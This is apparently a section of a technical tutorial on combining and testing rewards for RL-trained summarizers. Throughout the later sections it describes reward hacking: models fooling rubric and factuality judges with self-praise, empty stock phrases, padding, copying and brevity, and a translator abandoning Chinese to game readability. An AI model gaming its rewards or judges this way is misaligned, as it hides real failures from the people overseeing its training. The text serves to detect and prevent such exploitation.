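$$r=\begin{cases}\alpha+(1-\alpha)(1-\tau) & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\-(1-\alpha)(1-\tau) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, the reward for a correct answer is 0.98 if the compressor keeps a tenth of the text and 0.90 if it keeps half. For a wrong answer, the rewards are −0.18 and −0.10. Cutting more text therefore raises the reward when the answer is correct and lowers it when the answer is wrong. A high $\alpha$ gives accuracy more weight than length.

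Other systems supplement the question-answering reward in different ways. *Less Is More* (2025) gives partial credit for word overlap when an answer doesn't match exactly, because exact matches alone are too rare to guide training. *Mem-α* (2025) trains an agent to store information in memory and rewards correct answers and compression. It also has a language model judge whether each memory entry is valid, which could discourage entries that help answer the questions but make no sense as memories.

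### Checklists in place of questions

A checklist reward, often called a rubric, replaces questions with requirements such as "states how many schools closed". A language model marks each requirement as met or not, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks. This avoids comparing the wording of two answers, and it can cover qualities that are hard to test with a short-answer question. But the reward then depends on how strictly the model applies each requirement.

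*OPD Before RL* (2026) lists shortcuts that can earn credit from such a judge. A response may mention the grading criteria, declare itself complete and accurate, list what it should discuss without discussing it, or repeat a requirement's keywords without giving the explanation it calls for. For example, "This summary covers the number of schools closed" could pass a careless check without giving the number. To detect these cases, a second judge marks each item twice, once as usual and once excluding shortcuts. The difference between the two marks estimates how much of the score is undeserved.

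Checklists can also fail when the judge marks every item correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that judges with the checklist preferred the model after reinforcement learning, while judges without it preferred the original model. The gains were mostly on requirements to be complete or to include some item, and Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to important kinds of failure that the checklists left out.

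Part of the problem may be the weighted sum, which lets a summary offset a serious failure by meeting several easy requirements. If a summary gives the right city, date and number of schools but invents the cause of the closures, it still earns three quarters of the reward on four equally weighted items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related requirements that must all be met together. With all four items in one group, the summary would lose credit for the whole group because of the invented cause. An error that no item mentions would still not lower the reward.

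## Combining several rewards in one training run

When ROUGE is added to an entailment or question-answering score, a gain on one can hide a loss on the other. Researchers have combined rewards in five main ways.

| Method | How it works | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Multiply each reward by a constant and add the results | Simple, with the priorities stated openly |
| Alternating batches | Train on one reward in one batch and another in the next | No weights to choose |
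| Weights fitted to human ratings | Use the weights that best predict people's ratings of existing summaries | The weights reflect human judgment |
| Adjustment during training | Shift toward the reward that is lagging or that would help most | Responds to changes in the model |
| Threshold | Count one reward only if another is high enough | An easy reward can't make up for failure on an important one |

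The most common method is to add the rewards together with fixed weights. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, give ROUGE half the weight of a language-model judge, to discourage mere imitation of the references' wording. Finding good weights by trial and error can take many training runs. With three rewards and 100 possible weights for each, a full search would take a million, which Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020) set out to avoid in *DORB*. Fitting the weights to human ratings takes less computation, and it kept summaries readable in the experiments of Scialom and colleagues, but their ratings were of older models' summaries. The KL penalty is also a term in a weighted sum, and in Roit and colleagues' experiments, summaries were shorter when its weight was lower.

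### Equal weights and unequal spread

Two rewards with the same weight can have different amounts of influence on training. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the differences between sampled summaries matter. As an invented example, suppose a model writes four summaries of one article, and the total reward is ROUGE-L plus an entailment probability.

| Summary | ROUGE-L | Entailment | Sum | Push from the sum | Push after separate normalization |
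|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.96 | −0.20 | +0.89 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.72 | −1.40 | −0.89 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.90 | 1.28 | +1.40 | +0.89 |
| D | 0.34 | 0.70 | 1.04 | +0.20 | −0.89 |

When the rewards are summed, the push on each summary is its total reward minus the average of 1.00, divided by the standard deviation of 0.20. These pushes rank the summaries in the same order as entailment does. Training makes summary A less likely even though it has the best ROUGE score and nearly average entailment, and makes summary D more likely despite its having the worst ROUGE score. Entailment dominates the sum because its standard deviation is 0.22, five times that of ROUGE.

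The remedy is to normalize each reward before adding:

$$A_i=\sum_{k}\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for summary $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation within the group. Summary A is 1.34 standard deviations above average on ROUGE and 0.45 below on entailment, for a total of +0.89. Training now favors both A and C.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $k$ and the advantage computed from their sum is $\sigma_k/\sigma$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ and $\sigma$ is that of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

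Multiplying ROUGE by five would have the same effect in the example, but the spread differs between articles and changes during training. Rescaling all the weights by the same factor so that they add up to one has no effect because GRPO divides that factor out.

Separate normalization also has drawbacks. If all four entailment probabilities lay between 0.97 and 0.98, it would magnify differences that may be only classifier noise. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives an unreliable scorer as much influence as a reliable one. When they combined a reward model that favors long answers with a reward for matching the reference's length, training with separate normalization barely changed either score.

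### Alternating saliency and entailment

Pasunuru and Bansal alternated rewards between batches to avoid balancing their scales. This probably only partly works, because each self-critical update is proportional to the difference in reward between the sampled and greedy summaries. A reward with five times the spread therefore produces updates about five times as large in its own batches. Over many batches, the effect should be close to that of an equally weighted sum. Alternating would solve the problem under GRPO, which divides each batch's reward by its own standard deviation.

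The table shows their results on CNN/Daily Mail, including the two combinations.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 39.99 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| ROUGESal | 40.36 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| Entail | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| ROUGE-L and Entail | 40.37 | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| ROUGESal and Entail | 40.43 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

Adding Entail to ROUGESal raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.07 points, from 40.36 to 40.43, and the combined model's METEOR score was still lower than that of Entail alone. Any larger benefit would have to be in a quality these overlap scores don't measure, such as truthfulness, but Pasunuru and Bansal report no entailment or cloze results for the combined model.

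The gain was much larger on DUC-2002, a set of 567 documents not seen in training. The combined model scored 38.95 on ROUGE-1, compared with 35.97 for training on ROUGE-L and 35.50 for imitation. This suggests that the model learned something more general than the style of CNN/Daily Mail's bullet points. But METEOR, which favors recall, also rose from 14.50 to 16.47, so longer summaries could explain part of the gain. The test didn't include models trained on ROUGESal or Entail alone, so it's unclear whether both were needed.

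In the human test, crowdworkers compared 100 of the combined model's summaries with those of the pointer-generator, an earlier model trained by imitation. They preferred the combined model for relevance 55 to 34, with 11 undecided, and for readability 54 to 33, with 13 undecided. They didn't see summaries from a model trained on ROUGE alone, so the preference could come from reinforcement learning on ROUGE, which improved human ratings in the 2017 mixed-loss experiment without any added reward.

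In *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), alternating between rewards improved entailment less than training on entailment alone. The models summarized answers from Yahoo! Answers, and the three rewards were ROUGE-L, entailment of the summary by the source, and a measure of how widely the summary's sentences range in meaning. Training on entailment alone raised the entailment score from 48.13 to 56.68. Alternating all three rewards raised it only to 51.18, about a third of that gain, which is roughly what one might expect when entailment gets a third of the batches. Two annotators still rated the combined model more faithful than the imitation model (4.13 against 3.72 out of 5), but they did not rate the models trained on single rewards.

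### Choosing the reward with a bandit algorithm

*DORB* replaces the fixed rotation with a bandit algorithm, which chooses a reward to train on in each round, favoring those that have produced good results while still trying the others. After each round, Pasunuru and colleagues measure all the rewards on held-out data, rescale each according to its recent range, and use the average as the score for that choice. A second version first finds the reward that is lagging most, then uses a separate bandit to choose which reward to train on to improve it.

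The experiments covered writing questions and turning database entries into sentences, but not summarization. For question writing, the rewards were ROUGE-L, similarity to the reference question, and whether a question-answering model could answer the generated question.

| Training | BLEU-4, questions | Relevance, questions (1 to 5) | Relevance, database text (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L only | 18.03 | 4.28 | 4.61 |
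| Alternating rewards | 18.36 | 4.40 | 4.68 |
| Single bandit | 18.68 | 4.56 | 4.79 |
| Two-level bandit | 18.55 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

Human raters scored the bandit models significantly higher on relevance than both the alternating model and the ROUGE-only model, which was missing from the ratings in 2018. Coherence hardly changed. Choosing rewards at random gave a BLEU-4 score of 18.31, about the same as alternating them, so the benefit seems to come from which rewards the bandit chose rather than from irregular switching.

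Results from the two-level version also showed that training on ROUGE-L was not always the best way to raise ROUGE-L. The bandit responsible for that score assigned more of the training to the other two rewards. But the bandit's feedback came only from the automatic scores used as rewards, so it cannot detect an exploit that raises all of them.

### Handling conflicts between rewards

Changing how often each reward is used doesn't help much if improving one makes another worse. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, tried two ways of handling such conflicts. Their rewards were UniEval's scores for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. UniEval is a question-answering model trained to grade text.

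The first method uses only the lowest of the four scores as the reward, so a summary can't make up for poor fluency with high relevance. This makes sense only if the scores share a scale. With ROUGE-L around 0.4 and entailment usually higher, ROUGE would nearly always be the lowest score, and entailment would rarely affect the reward.

The second method works on gradients, the directions in which to change the model's parameters to improve each score. If the gradients $g_p$ and $g_q$ for two scores point in partly opposite directions, so that $g_p\cdot g_q<0$, the method replaces the first with

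$$g_p-\frac{g_p\cdot g_q}{\lVert g_q\rVert^2}\,g_q.$$

This removes the part of $g_p$ that would lower the other score, so a small step in the new direction leaves that score about the same.

Ryu and colleagues compared both methods with simpler ones on BillSum, a dataset of US legislation.

| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
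| Sum of rewards | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Sum of losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| Lowest score | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| Gradient projection | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |

Adding the four rewards together cut fluency almost in half while raising the other three scores. The average of the four also fell, so unstable training is a more likely explanation than a worthwhile trade-off. Adding four scores makes the reward about four times as large relative to a single KL penalty, whereas adding four losses can apply the penalty four times. This difference would explain why summing the losses worked almost as well as the more elaborate methods.

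Three experts in government documents rated summaries of ten bills. Gradient projection raised the rating for faithfulness from 3.81 to 4.42 out of 5 and the rating for including only important information from 3.81 to 4.55. The experts did not compare gradient projection with the simpler methods. However, the summaries shrank from 73 words to 37, and none of the four rating criteria covered missing important information. On CNN/Daily Mail, QuestEval, which uses questions from both the article and the summary, fell from 0.594 to 0.556 while the UniEval average rose.

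In *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) multiply the rewards because they consider gradient projection too computationally demanding for large language models. For each reward, they subtract the lowest score in the group from the summary's score and add 0.1, then multiply the results. In the invented example, summary A would get 0.22 × 0.30 = 0.066, above the group's average of 0.058, while D would get 0.050. Like separate normalization, the product makes A more likely and D less likely.

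A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.879 across UniEval's four scores on CNN/Daily Mail before training with those scores as rewards. Training on their sum raised the average to 0.922, and training on their product raised it to 0.943. The product gave higher consistency than the sum (0.926 versus 0.903) but lower relevance (0.934 versus 0.954). UniEval provided both the rewards and the evaluation scores, and no people rated the summaries, so the gains show better optimization of UniEval but don't establish that the summaries improved.

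### Making one reward depend on another

Setting a threshold on one reward gives it priority over the others, which adding the rewards together can only approximate. *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality* (Dixit, Wang and Chen, 2023) applied this idea to the choice of training examples. It used FactCC to divide candidate summaries into supported and unsupported groups, then selected the supported summaries with the highest ROUGE scores and the unsupported ones with the lowest. Contrastive training then taught the summarizer to prefer the selected supported summaries to the unsupported ones.

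On XSum, this raised the share of summaries that FactCC accepted from 24.3% to 30.5%, while ROUGE-L barely changed, from 39.3 to 39.5. Selecting by FactCC alone gave almost the same acceptance rate, 29.8%, but lowered ROUGE-L to 38.3. The error score from DAE, a factuality scorer not used in selection, also fell slightly, from 0.426 to 0.417.

In reinforcement learning, a threshold can stop a model from optimizing the easier reward first. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Their method normalizes each reward separately, much like that of Ichihara and colleagues, and then normalizes the total across the batch. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, but its accuracy fell at first. For a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect.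 The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The results below are for the larger model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Length reward | Normalization | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any answer | Sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any answer | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct answers | Sum | 53.3% | 29.2% |
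| Only for correct answers | Separate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of the threshold and separate normalization beat the untrained model's accuracy. Summarization training could use the same rule by giving the ROUGE or length reward only when an entailment classifier accepts the summary. However, entailment classifiers make mistakes, while correctness in mathematics is easy to check. Any false summary the classifier accepted would still earn the full ROUGE or length reward.

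### Shortcuts that satisfy several rewards

A second reward removes the incentive to take a shortcut if the shortcut lowers that reward by enough. Adding "never" to a sentence can raise ROUGESal, but a good classifier would give the sentence a low Entail score. Padding a summary with long false sentences can raise Entail, but it lowers the precision part of ROUGESal. Repeating a detail from the reference that the source article doesn't support raises both rewards, because both compare the summary with the same human-written text.

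Adding a second reward helped in one of Mei and colleagues' experiments on conversation summaries. Training a 3-billion-parameter model only on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, raised BERTScore from 76.6 to 83.1 but lowered ROUGE-1 from 50.9 to 47.2. Adding ROUGE to the reward raised ROUGE-1 to 58.0 without lowering BERTScore. Both scores compare the summary with a reference summary, so these results don't show that the summaries became more faithful to the conversations.

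One experiment on SAMSum added a language-model judge to BERTScore, ROUGE and length rewards. The judge scores summaries on key information, implied meaning, faithfulness and brevity. Adding it raised the share of claims supported by the conversation from 68.5% to 83.5% and lowered ROUGE-1 by one point. A separate classifier measured support, so this is better evidence than a rise in the judge's own score, though no people rated the summaries.

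A second reward may not stop a model from exploiting the first, even when it penalizes the exploit. Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Chinese, rewarding both accuracy and readability. The model learned to raise its readability score by not writing in Chinese. The accuracy reward should have prevented this, but its scores varied less than the readability scores, so it had less influence on training. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's.

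| Training | Output not in Chinese | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| Sum | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Separate normalization | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| Sum, with penalty for other languages | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Separate normalization, with penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Normalizing each reward separately gave the accuracy reward enough influence to stop the model from using the shortcut. A simple penalty worked about as well, but it could be added only after someone had noticed the problem.

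Normalization can't help when a shortcut raises every reward. Song and colleagues found that summaries became extremely short when they trained on UniEval's four scores alone. They attribute this to unstable training, but a very short summary can still be coherent, consistent, fluent and limited to important content. The shorter summaries in Ryu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that brevity can be a shortcut.

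To prevent this, Song and colleagues added a length reward based on the compression ratio, the article's length divided by the summary's:

$$R_{length}=\frac{1}{1+(x/16)^2},$$

where $x$ is the difference between the summary's ratio and the average for human summaries. Suppose that average is 15 and the article has 750 words. A 50-word summary gets the full reward of 1, and a 25-word summary gets 0.53. A complete copy of the article gets 0.57, so the length reward discourages copying everything about as much as it discourages halving the summary. Preventing copying is left mainly to UniEval's relevance score.

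## How to test whether a reward was repaired or exploited

Very short or mostly copied summaries can satisfy several rewards at once, so rising scores don't show that the summaries improved. The five steps below help tell improvement from exploitation. The first three are automatic, while the last two take more effort but give stronger evidence.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
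| 1. Before training, score empty, copied and shuffled summaries | Bad text that the scorer rates highly | Which of these flaws the summarizer will exploit |
| 2. During training, track length, copying and repeated templates | Omission, padding, copying and stock sentences | False statements of normal length and wording |
| 3. Score each checkpoint with a second scorer built differently | Gains that depend on the first scorer's mistakes | Mistakes that both scorers make |
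| 4. Have people rate a sample without knowing which system wrote each summary | Losses that no automatic score measures | Rare errors, and anything the raters aren't asked about |
| 5. Compare with a run of the same architecture trained only on ROUGE | Gains that would have occurred without the added reward | Exploits common to both runs |

### Scoring bad summaries before training

Scoring an empty summary shows how many questions the question-answering model can guess. In the Summary Loop, it guessed a third of the blanks. Scoring a complete copy of the article shows whether the reward penalizes failing to select. If a good summary scores nearly as well with its words in random order, the scorer mostly detects keywords. A useful scorer should also lower the score of a good summary when one name is changed or one "not" is added. *GO FIGURE* (2020) makes this last test more systematic. It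 proposes that a factuality metric should fall as a summary gains errors, across different subjects and types of error.

Commonly used scorers fail tests like these. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) examined six metrics. Other researchers have used two of them, SummaC and UniEval, as rewards, and another two, AlignScore and MiniCheck, to check results. The remaining two were QuestEval and a prompt asking GPT-4o-mini for a score. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and wrote short phrases with no information about the article. One was an incomplete sentence, and another was a claim that the summary agreed with the document.

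On SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, a phrase of this kind alone scored over 0.2 points higher on average than the summary it replaced. Adding such a phrase to a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. In one example, chosen because the effect was large, the addition raised the AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. The prompted language model's scores hardly changed.

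Ramprasad and Wallace also took summaries with known errors and compared how metric scores changed after correcting the errors and after making harmless edits. QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after the corrections. For most of the other metrics, appending a random sentence from the source often raised the score at least as much as a correction did, even though the error remained. A summarizer could easily learn to pad its summaries this way, and ordinary training is much more likely to produce a copied sentence than an odd phrase about the document.

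### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a bad habit only if the model sometimes shows it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to solve math problems using GRPO. The only reward came from a language-model judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges accepted responses that contained no solution, such as a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase. For each such pattern, Lyu and colleagues calculated its exposure before training:

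$$E=N\,p\,a,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of the model's responses that follow the pattern, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. Suppose there are 256 responses per step. A pattern that makes up 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that makes up 0.5% and fools it 90% of the time has an exposure of only 1.2, so the model should exploit the first pattern sooner.

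Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to produce 14 patterns at different rates, then ran 36 main experiments with seven judges. The model exploited the judge in 12 of them. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

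Without the fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the patterns, and the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. A scorer that gives high marks to shuffled words may therefore be harmless if the summarizer never shuffles words. Short summaries, copied sentences and repeated phrases are probably more dangerous because summarizers already produce them. To estimate $p$, Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses per fine-tuned model, about 5% of the number in one training run. A team training a summarizer could estimate $p$ the same way, by sampling summaries.

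The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of four runs where exposure and acceptance rate pointed to different patterns, the model later switched to the pattern the judge accepted more often. Fixing one flaw can also lead the model to exploit another, so the team should repeat the calculation on later checkpoints.

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO helps to explain why. If a judge gives one point to an accepted response and none to a rejected one, and accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, the push on each accepted response is

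$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted response gets a push of 2.47 when it is the only one accepted, but only 0.54 when six are accepted. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only response that earns anything, so it has a large effect. Summarization rewards are usually not all-or-nothing, but articles where most sampled summaries score badly are still a good place to look for exploits first.

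### Tracking length and copying

Some exploits can be detected without a scorer. Measuring average length would have revealed the half-length summaries that Roit and colleagues' smallest model produced, and counting repeated sentence patterns exposed the Summary Loop's templates. Copying is harder to interpret because it often makes summaries more accurate.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy copying alone can provide. They used Gigaword, which pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline. They divided the training pairs into four groups by how many of the headline's words came from the source, then trained a separate BART model on each. None of these control models used a method for improving faithfulness. Three raters checked each of 200 headlines per model.

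In the table below, the last column is a straight-line estimate between the two control models with the most similar amount of copying.

| Model | Words found in the source | Faithfulness (raters) | Expected from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| Control, second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| Control, third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Control, most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
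| Trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training on supported words | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation ignores training examples to which the model assigns very low probability, since these often contain unsupported details. The next method trains only on words that DAE labels as supported. Both improved on the ordinary model by three or four points, but neither did better than a control with the same amount of copying. The selector did outperform such a control. It took the headlines from the four control models and picked the one with the least copying that a classifier labeled faithful.

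Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the two earlier methods gained mainly by copying more, but their figures don't fully support this. According to the control models, going from 76.1% to 79.6% copied words should add less than a point of faithfulness, but loss truncation gained 3.8. The ordinary model was less faithful than expected for how much it copied, and both methods corrected most of that shortfall. The figures still show that a team could have got the same faithfulness by selecting training examples for copying, without any factuality method.

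An entailment reward needs the same comparison. Li and colleagues' headline model made fewer errors after entailment training, but it also used fewer words from outside the source, and the study had no control model that copied equally often. Recording the share of copied words and the average length of copied passages at each checkpoint would make this comparison possible.

### Choosing a second scorer

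Two scorers can have different designs and still make the same mistakes. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) compared FactCC and DAE with human faithfulness ratings of CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 16 systems. FactCC learned mainly from artificial errors and DAE from human labels, but both correlated more strongly with the average length of copied passages (0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE) than with the ratings (0.36 and 0.38).

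Durmus and colleagues then tested how often each score correctly identified the more faithful of two systems, where guessing would be right half the time. They first tested all pairs, then only pairs of systems that were faithful and copied relatively little.

| Score | All pairs | Faithful systems with little copying |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of copied passages | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
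| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Classifier trained to ignore copying | 85.3% | 59.2% |

In the first column, FactCC and DAE do well, but no better than a simple measure of copying. In the second column, where copying no longer separates good systems from bad ones, FactCC and DAE both do worse than guessing. Dixit and colleagues selected training summaries with FactCC and checked the result with DAE, so more copying could have improved both scores.

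The classifier in the last row has a component for predicting the amount of copying from the classifier's internal representation. Training changes the representation so that this prediction fails but the representation stays useful for judging faithfulness. The classifier does better on the difficult pairs but is still wrong on about 40% of them, and it was not used as a reward to train a summarizer in this study.

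Length and fluency cause similar problems in scorers for conversation. On one dataset, USL-H scores had a correlation of 0.51 with reply length and 0.50 with human ratings. MAUDE scores correlated more strongly with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, than with human ratings.

A question-answering metric is a natural second check on an entailment reward, but its individual questions don't reliably show where an error is. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) compares two such metrics against a simple rule that marks a word as wrong if it isn't in the article. The test summaries were ones in which people had marked the unsupported words. The table gives the F1 score for locating errors among the phrases that both question-answering metrics checked.

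| Method | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| QuestEval | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.13 | 0.49 |

A major cause is that questions written from a faulty summary repeat its errors. One summary mentions matchbox labels that somebody has collected for 15 years, but the article doesn't mention 15 years. The question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" therefore has no answer in the article, so the metric marks the matchbox labels as wrong, although they are correct. Shorter questions avoid some of these errors but can become ambiguous. Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions by hand for 150 summaries, and these worked no better than QAFactEval's own.

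Both metrics also excluded words outside names and noun phrases, which made up about a quarter of the unsupported words. But they were much more accurate on whole summaries than on individual phrases, so a team could use the total score to compare checkpoints. It should read the summaries to find out what changed.

A prompted language model is another candidate judge because it withstood the manipulations in Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments. However, it sometimes relies on background knowledge instead of the article. When Ramprasad and Wallace changed facts in the source, GPT-4o-mini preferred a true but unsupported statement to a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unchanged sources. The entailment classifier in Roit and colleagues' experiments seemed to make the same kind of mistake, so the language model might miss background knowledge that their summarizer added.

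The simplest safeguard is to run the bad summaries from the first step through both scorers. SummaC and AlignScore would be a poor pair by this test, because the same empty phrases wrongly raise both scores.

### Human ratings and a ROUGE-only comparison

Raters should see the article and the summaries, with the summaries in random order and nothing to identify the systems. They need to answer at least two questions: whether the summary says anything the article doesn't support, and whether it leaves out anything important. Without the second question, a reward that shortens summaries can look entirely successful.

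The ROUGE-only run should use the same starting model, training data, imitation weight, KL penalty and method of choosing the best checkpoint as the run with the added reward. Neither Pasunuru and Bansal nor Zhang and colleagues included a ROUGE-only model in their human ratings, and the one that Scialom and colleagues included was apparently trained with much less imitation.

### An invented run with four checkpoints

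Suppose a team trains a summarizer on ROUGE-L and an entailment score. The team also scores the summaries with a question-answering metric, and people rate 100 summaries from each checkpoint on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Updates | Trained scorer | Second scorer | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 6.1 | 60 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 6.8 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 6.7 | 49 |
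| 1,500 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 5.9 | 33 |

Selecting by the trained scorer would pick the last checkpoint, which people like least. Selecting by the second scorer would pick the third checkpoint. Between the second and third checkpoints, however, the trained scorer's score rises by 0.09 and the second scorer's by only 0.02, while the summaries get eight words shorter. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, two average ratings must differ by about 0.42 for the difference to be statistically significant, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these two checkpoints people prefer.

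The team should stop at 500 updates unless it can show that the eight missing words were mostly errors. It can check by reading summaries of the same articles from both checkpoints. If the later summaries have lost true and useful details, the model has already begun to earn entailment reward by omitting them. Training to 1,500 updates is clearly too long, since the second scorer's scores and the ratings both fall as the summaries shrink by almost half.

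Suppose the best checkpoint of the ROUGE-only run gets a rating of 6.6. The team can say that training improved the summaries, because 6.8 is significantly above 6.1, but not that the entailment reward helped, because establishing a difference of 0.2 would take about 430 summaries from each model. The team should also use new articles for that comparison, because the highest checkpoint rating tends to be partly due to chance.

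### How quality falls under stronger optimization

The invented table shows a pattern that Stiennon and colleagues saw in 2020 with an early model of human preference, even though such models were better targets than ROUGE.

Measuring such a curve with human ratings would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then trained a language model to raise a smaller model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the measure of true quality.

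Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, true quality closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly the gain disappears. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where quality is $\beta d^*$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, quality peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and is back where it started when $d$ is 7.4. The smaller reward model's score continues to rise well past the peak.

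Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Starting with a larger language model improved the initial outputs but hardly changed where quality peaked. The main limitation is that quality was measured by another, large reward model, so the experiments could not detect errors in that model's scores.

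This effect can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for DPO and related methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' work as its closest precedent.

### Current language models as judges

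Recent experiments show that models can also exploit language-model judges that score with a checklist. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws on purpose, so that they could separate real gains from exploitation. Their reward was

$$J_{biased}=J_{clean}+0.5\,b,$$

where $J_{clean}$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. Both the judge and the detector for that feature were 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the model in training had 4 billion parameters.

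The 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The full reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score fell or stopped improving. The table shows results on separate tests for models trained on health questions and on instruction following.

| Reward | Health test | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Ordinary judge | 47.4 | 33.3 |
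| Judge with a bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Judge with a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the full reward and the ordinary score were far apart and a large share of high-scoring responses had the irrelevant feature. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478, so a short trial run could have missed it. Exploitation began sooner when the feature had been more common in good responses early in training. Brevity and copying may be easy exploits to discover because they often accompany accurate summaries.

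The same experiments show the risk of using one language model to check another. On Arena-Hard, a general test also judged by a language model, the model trained with the self-praise bonus on instructions scored 10.5, versus 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learned habits happened to match that judge's preferences.

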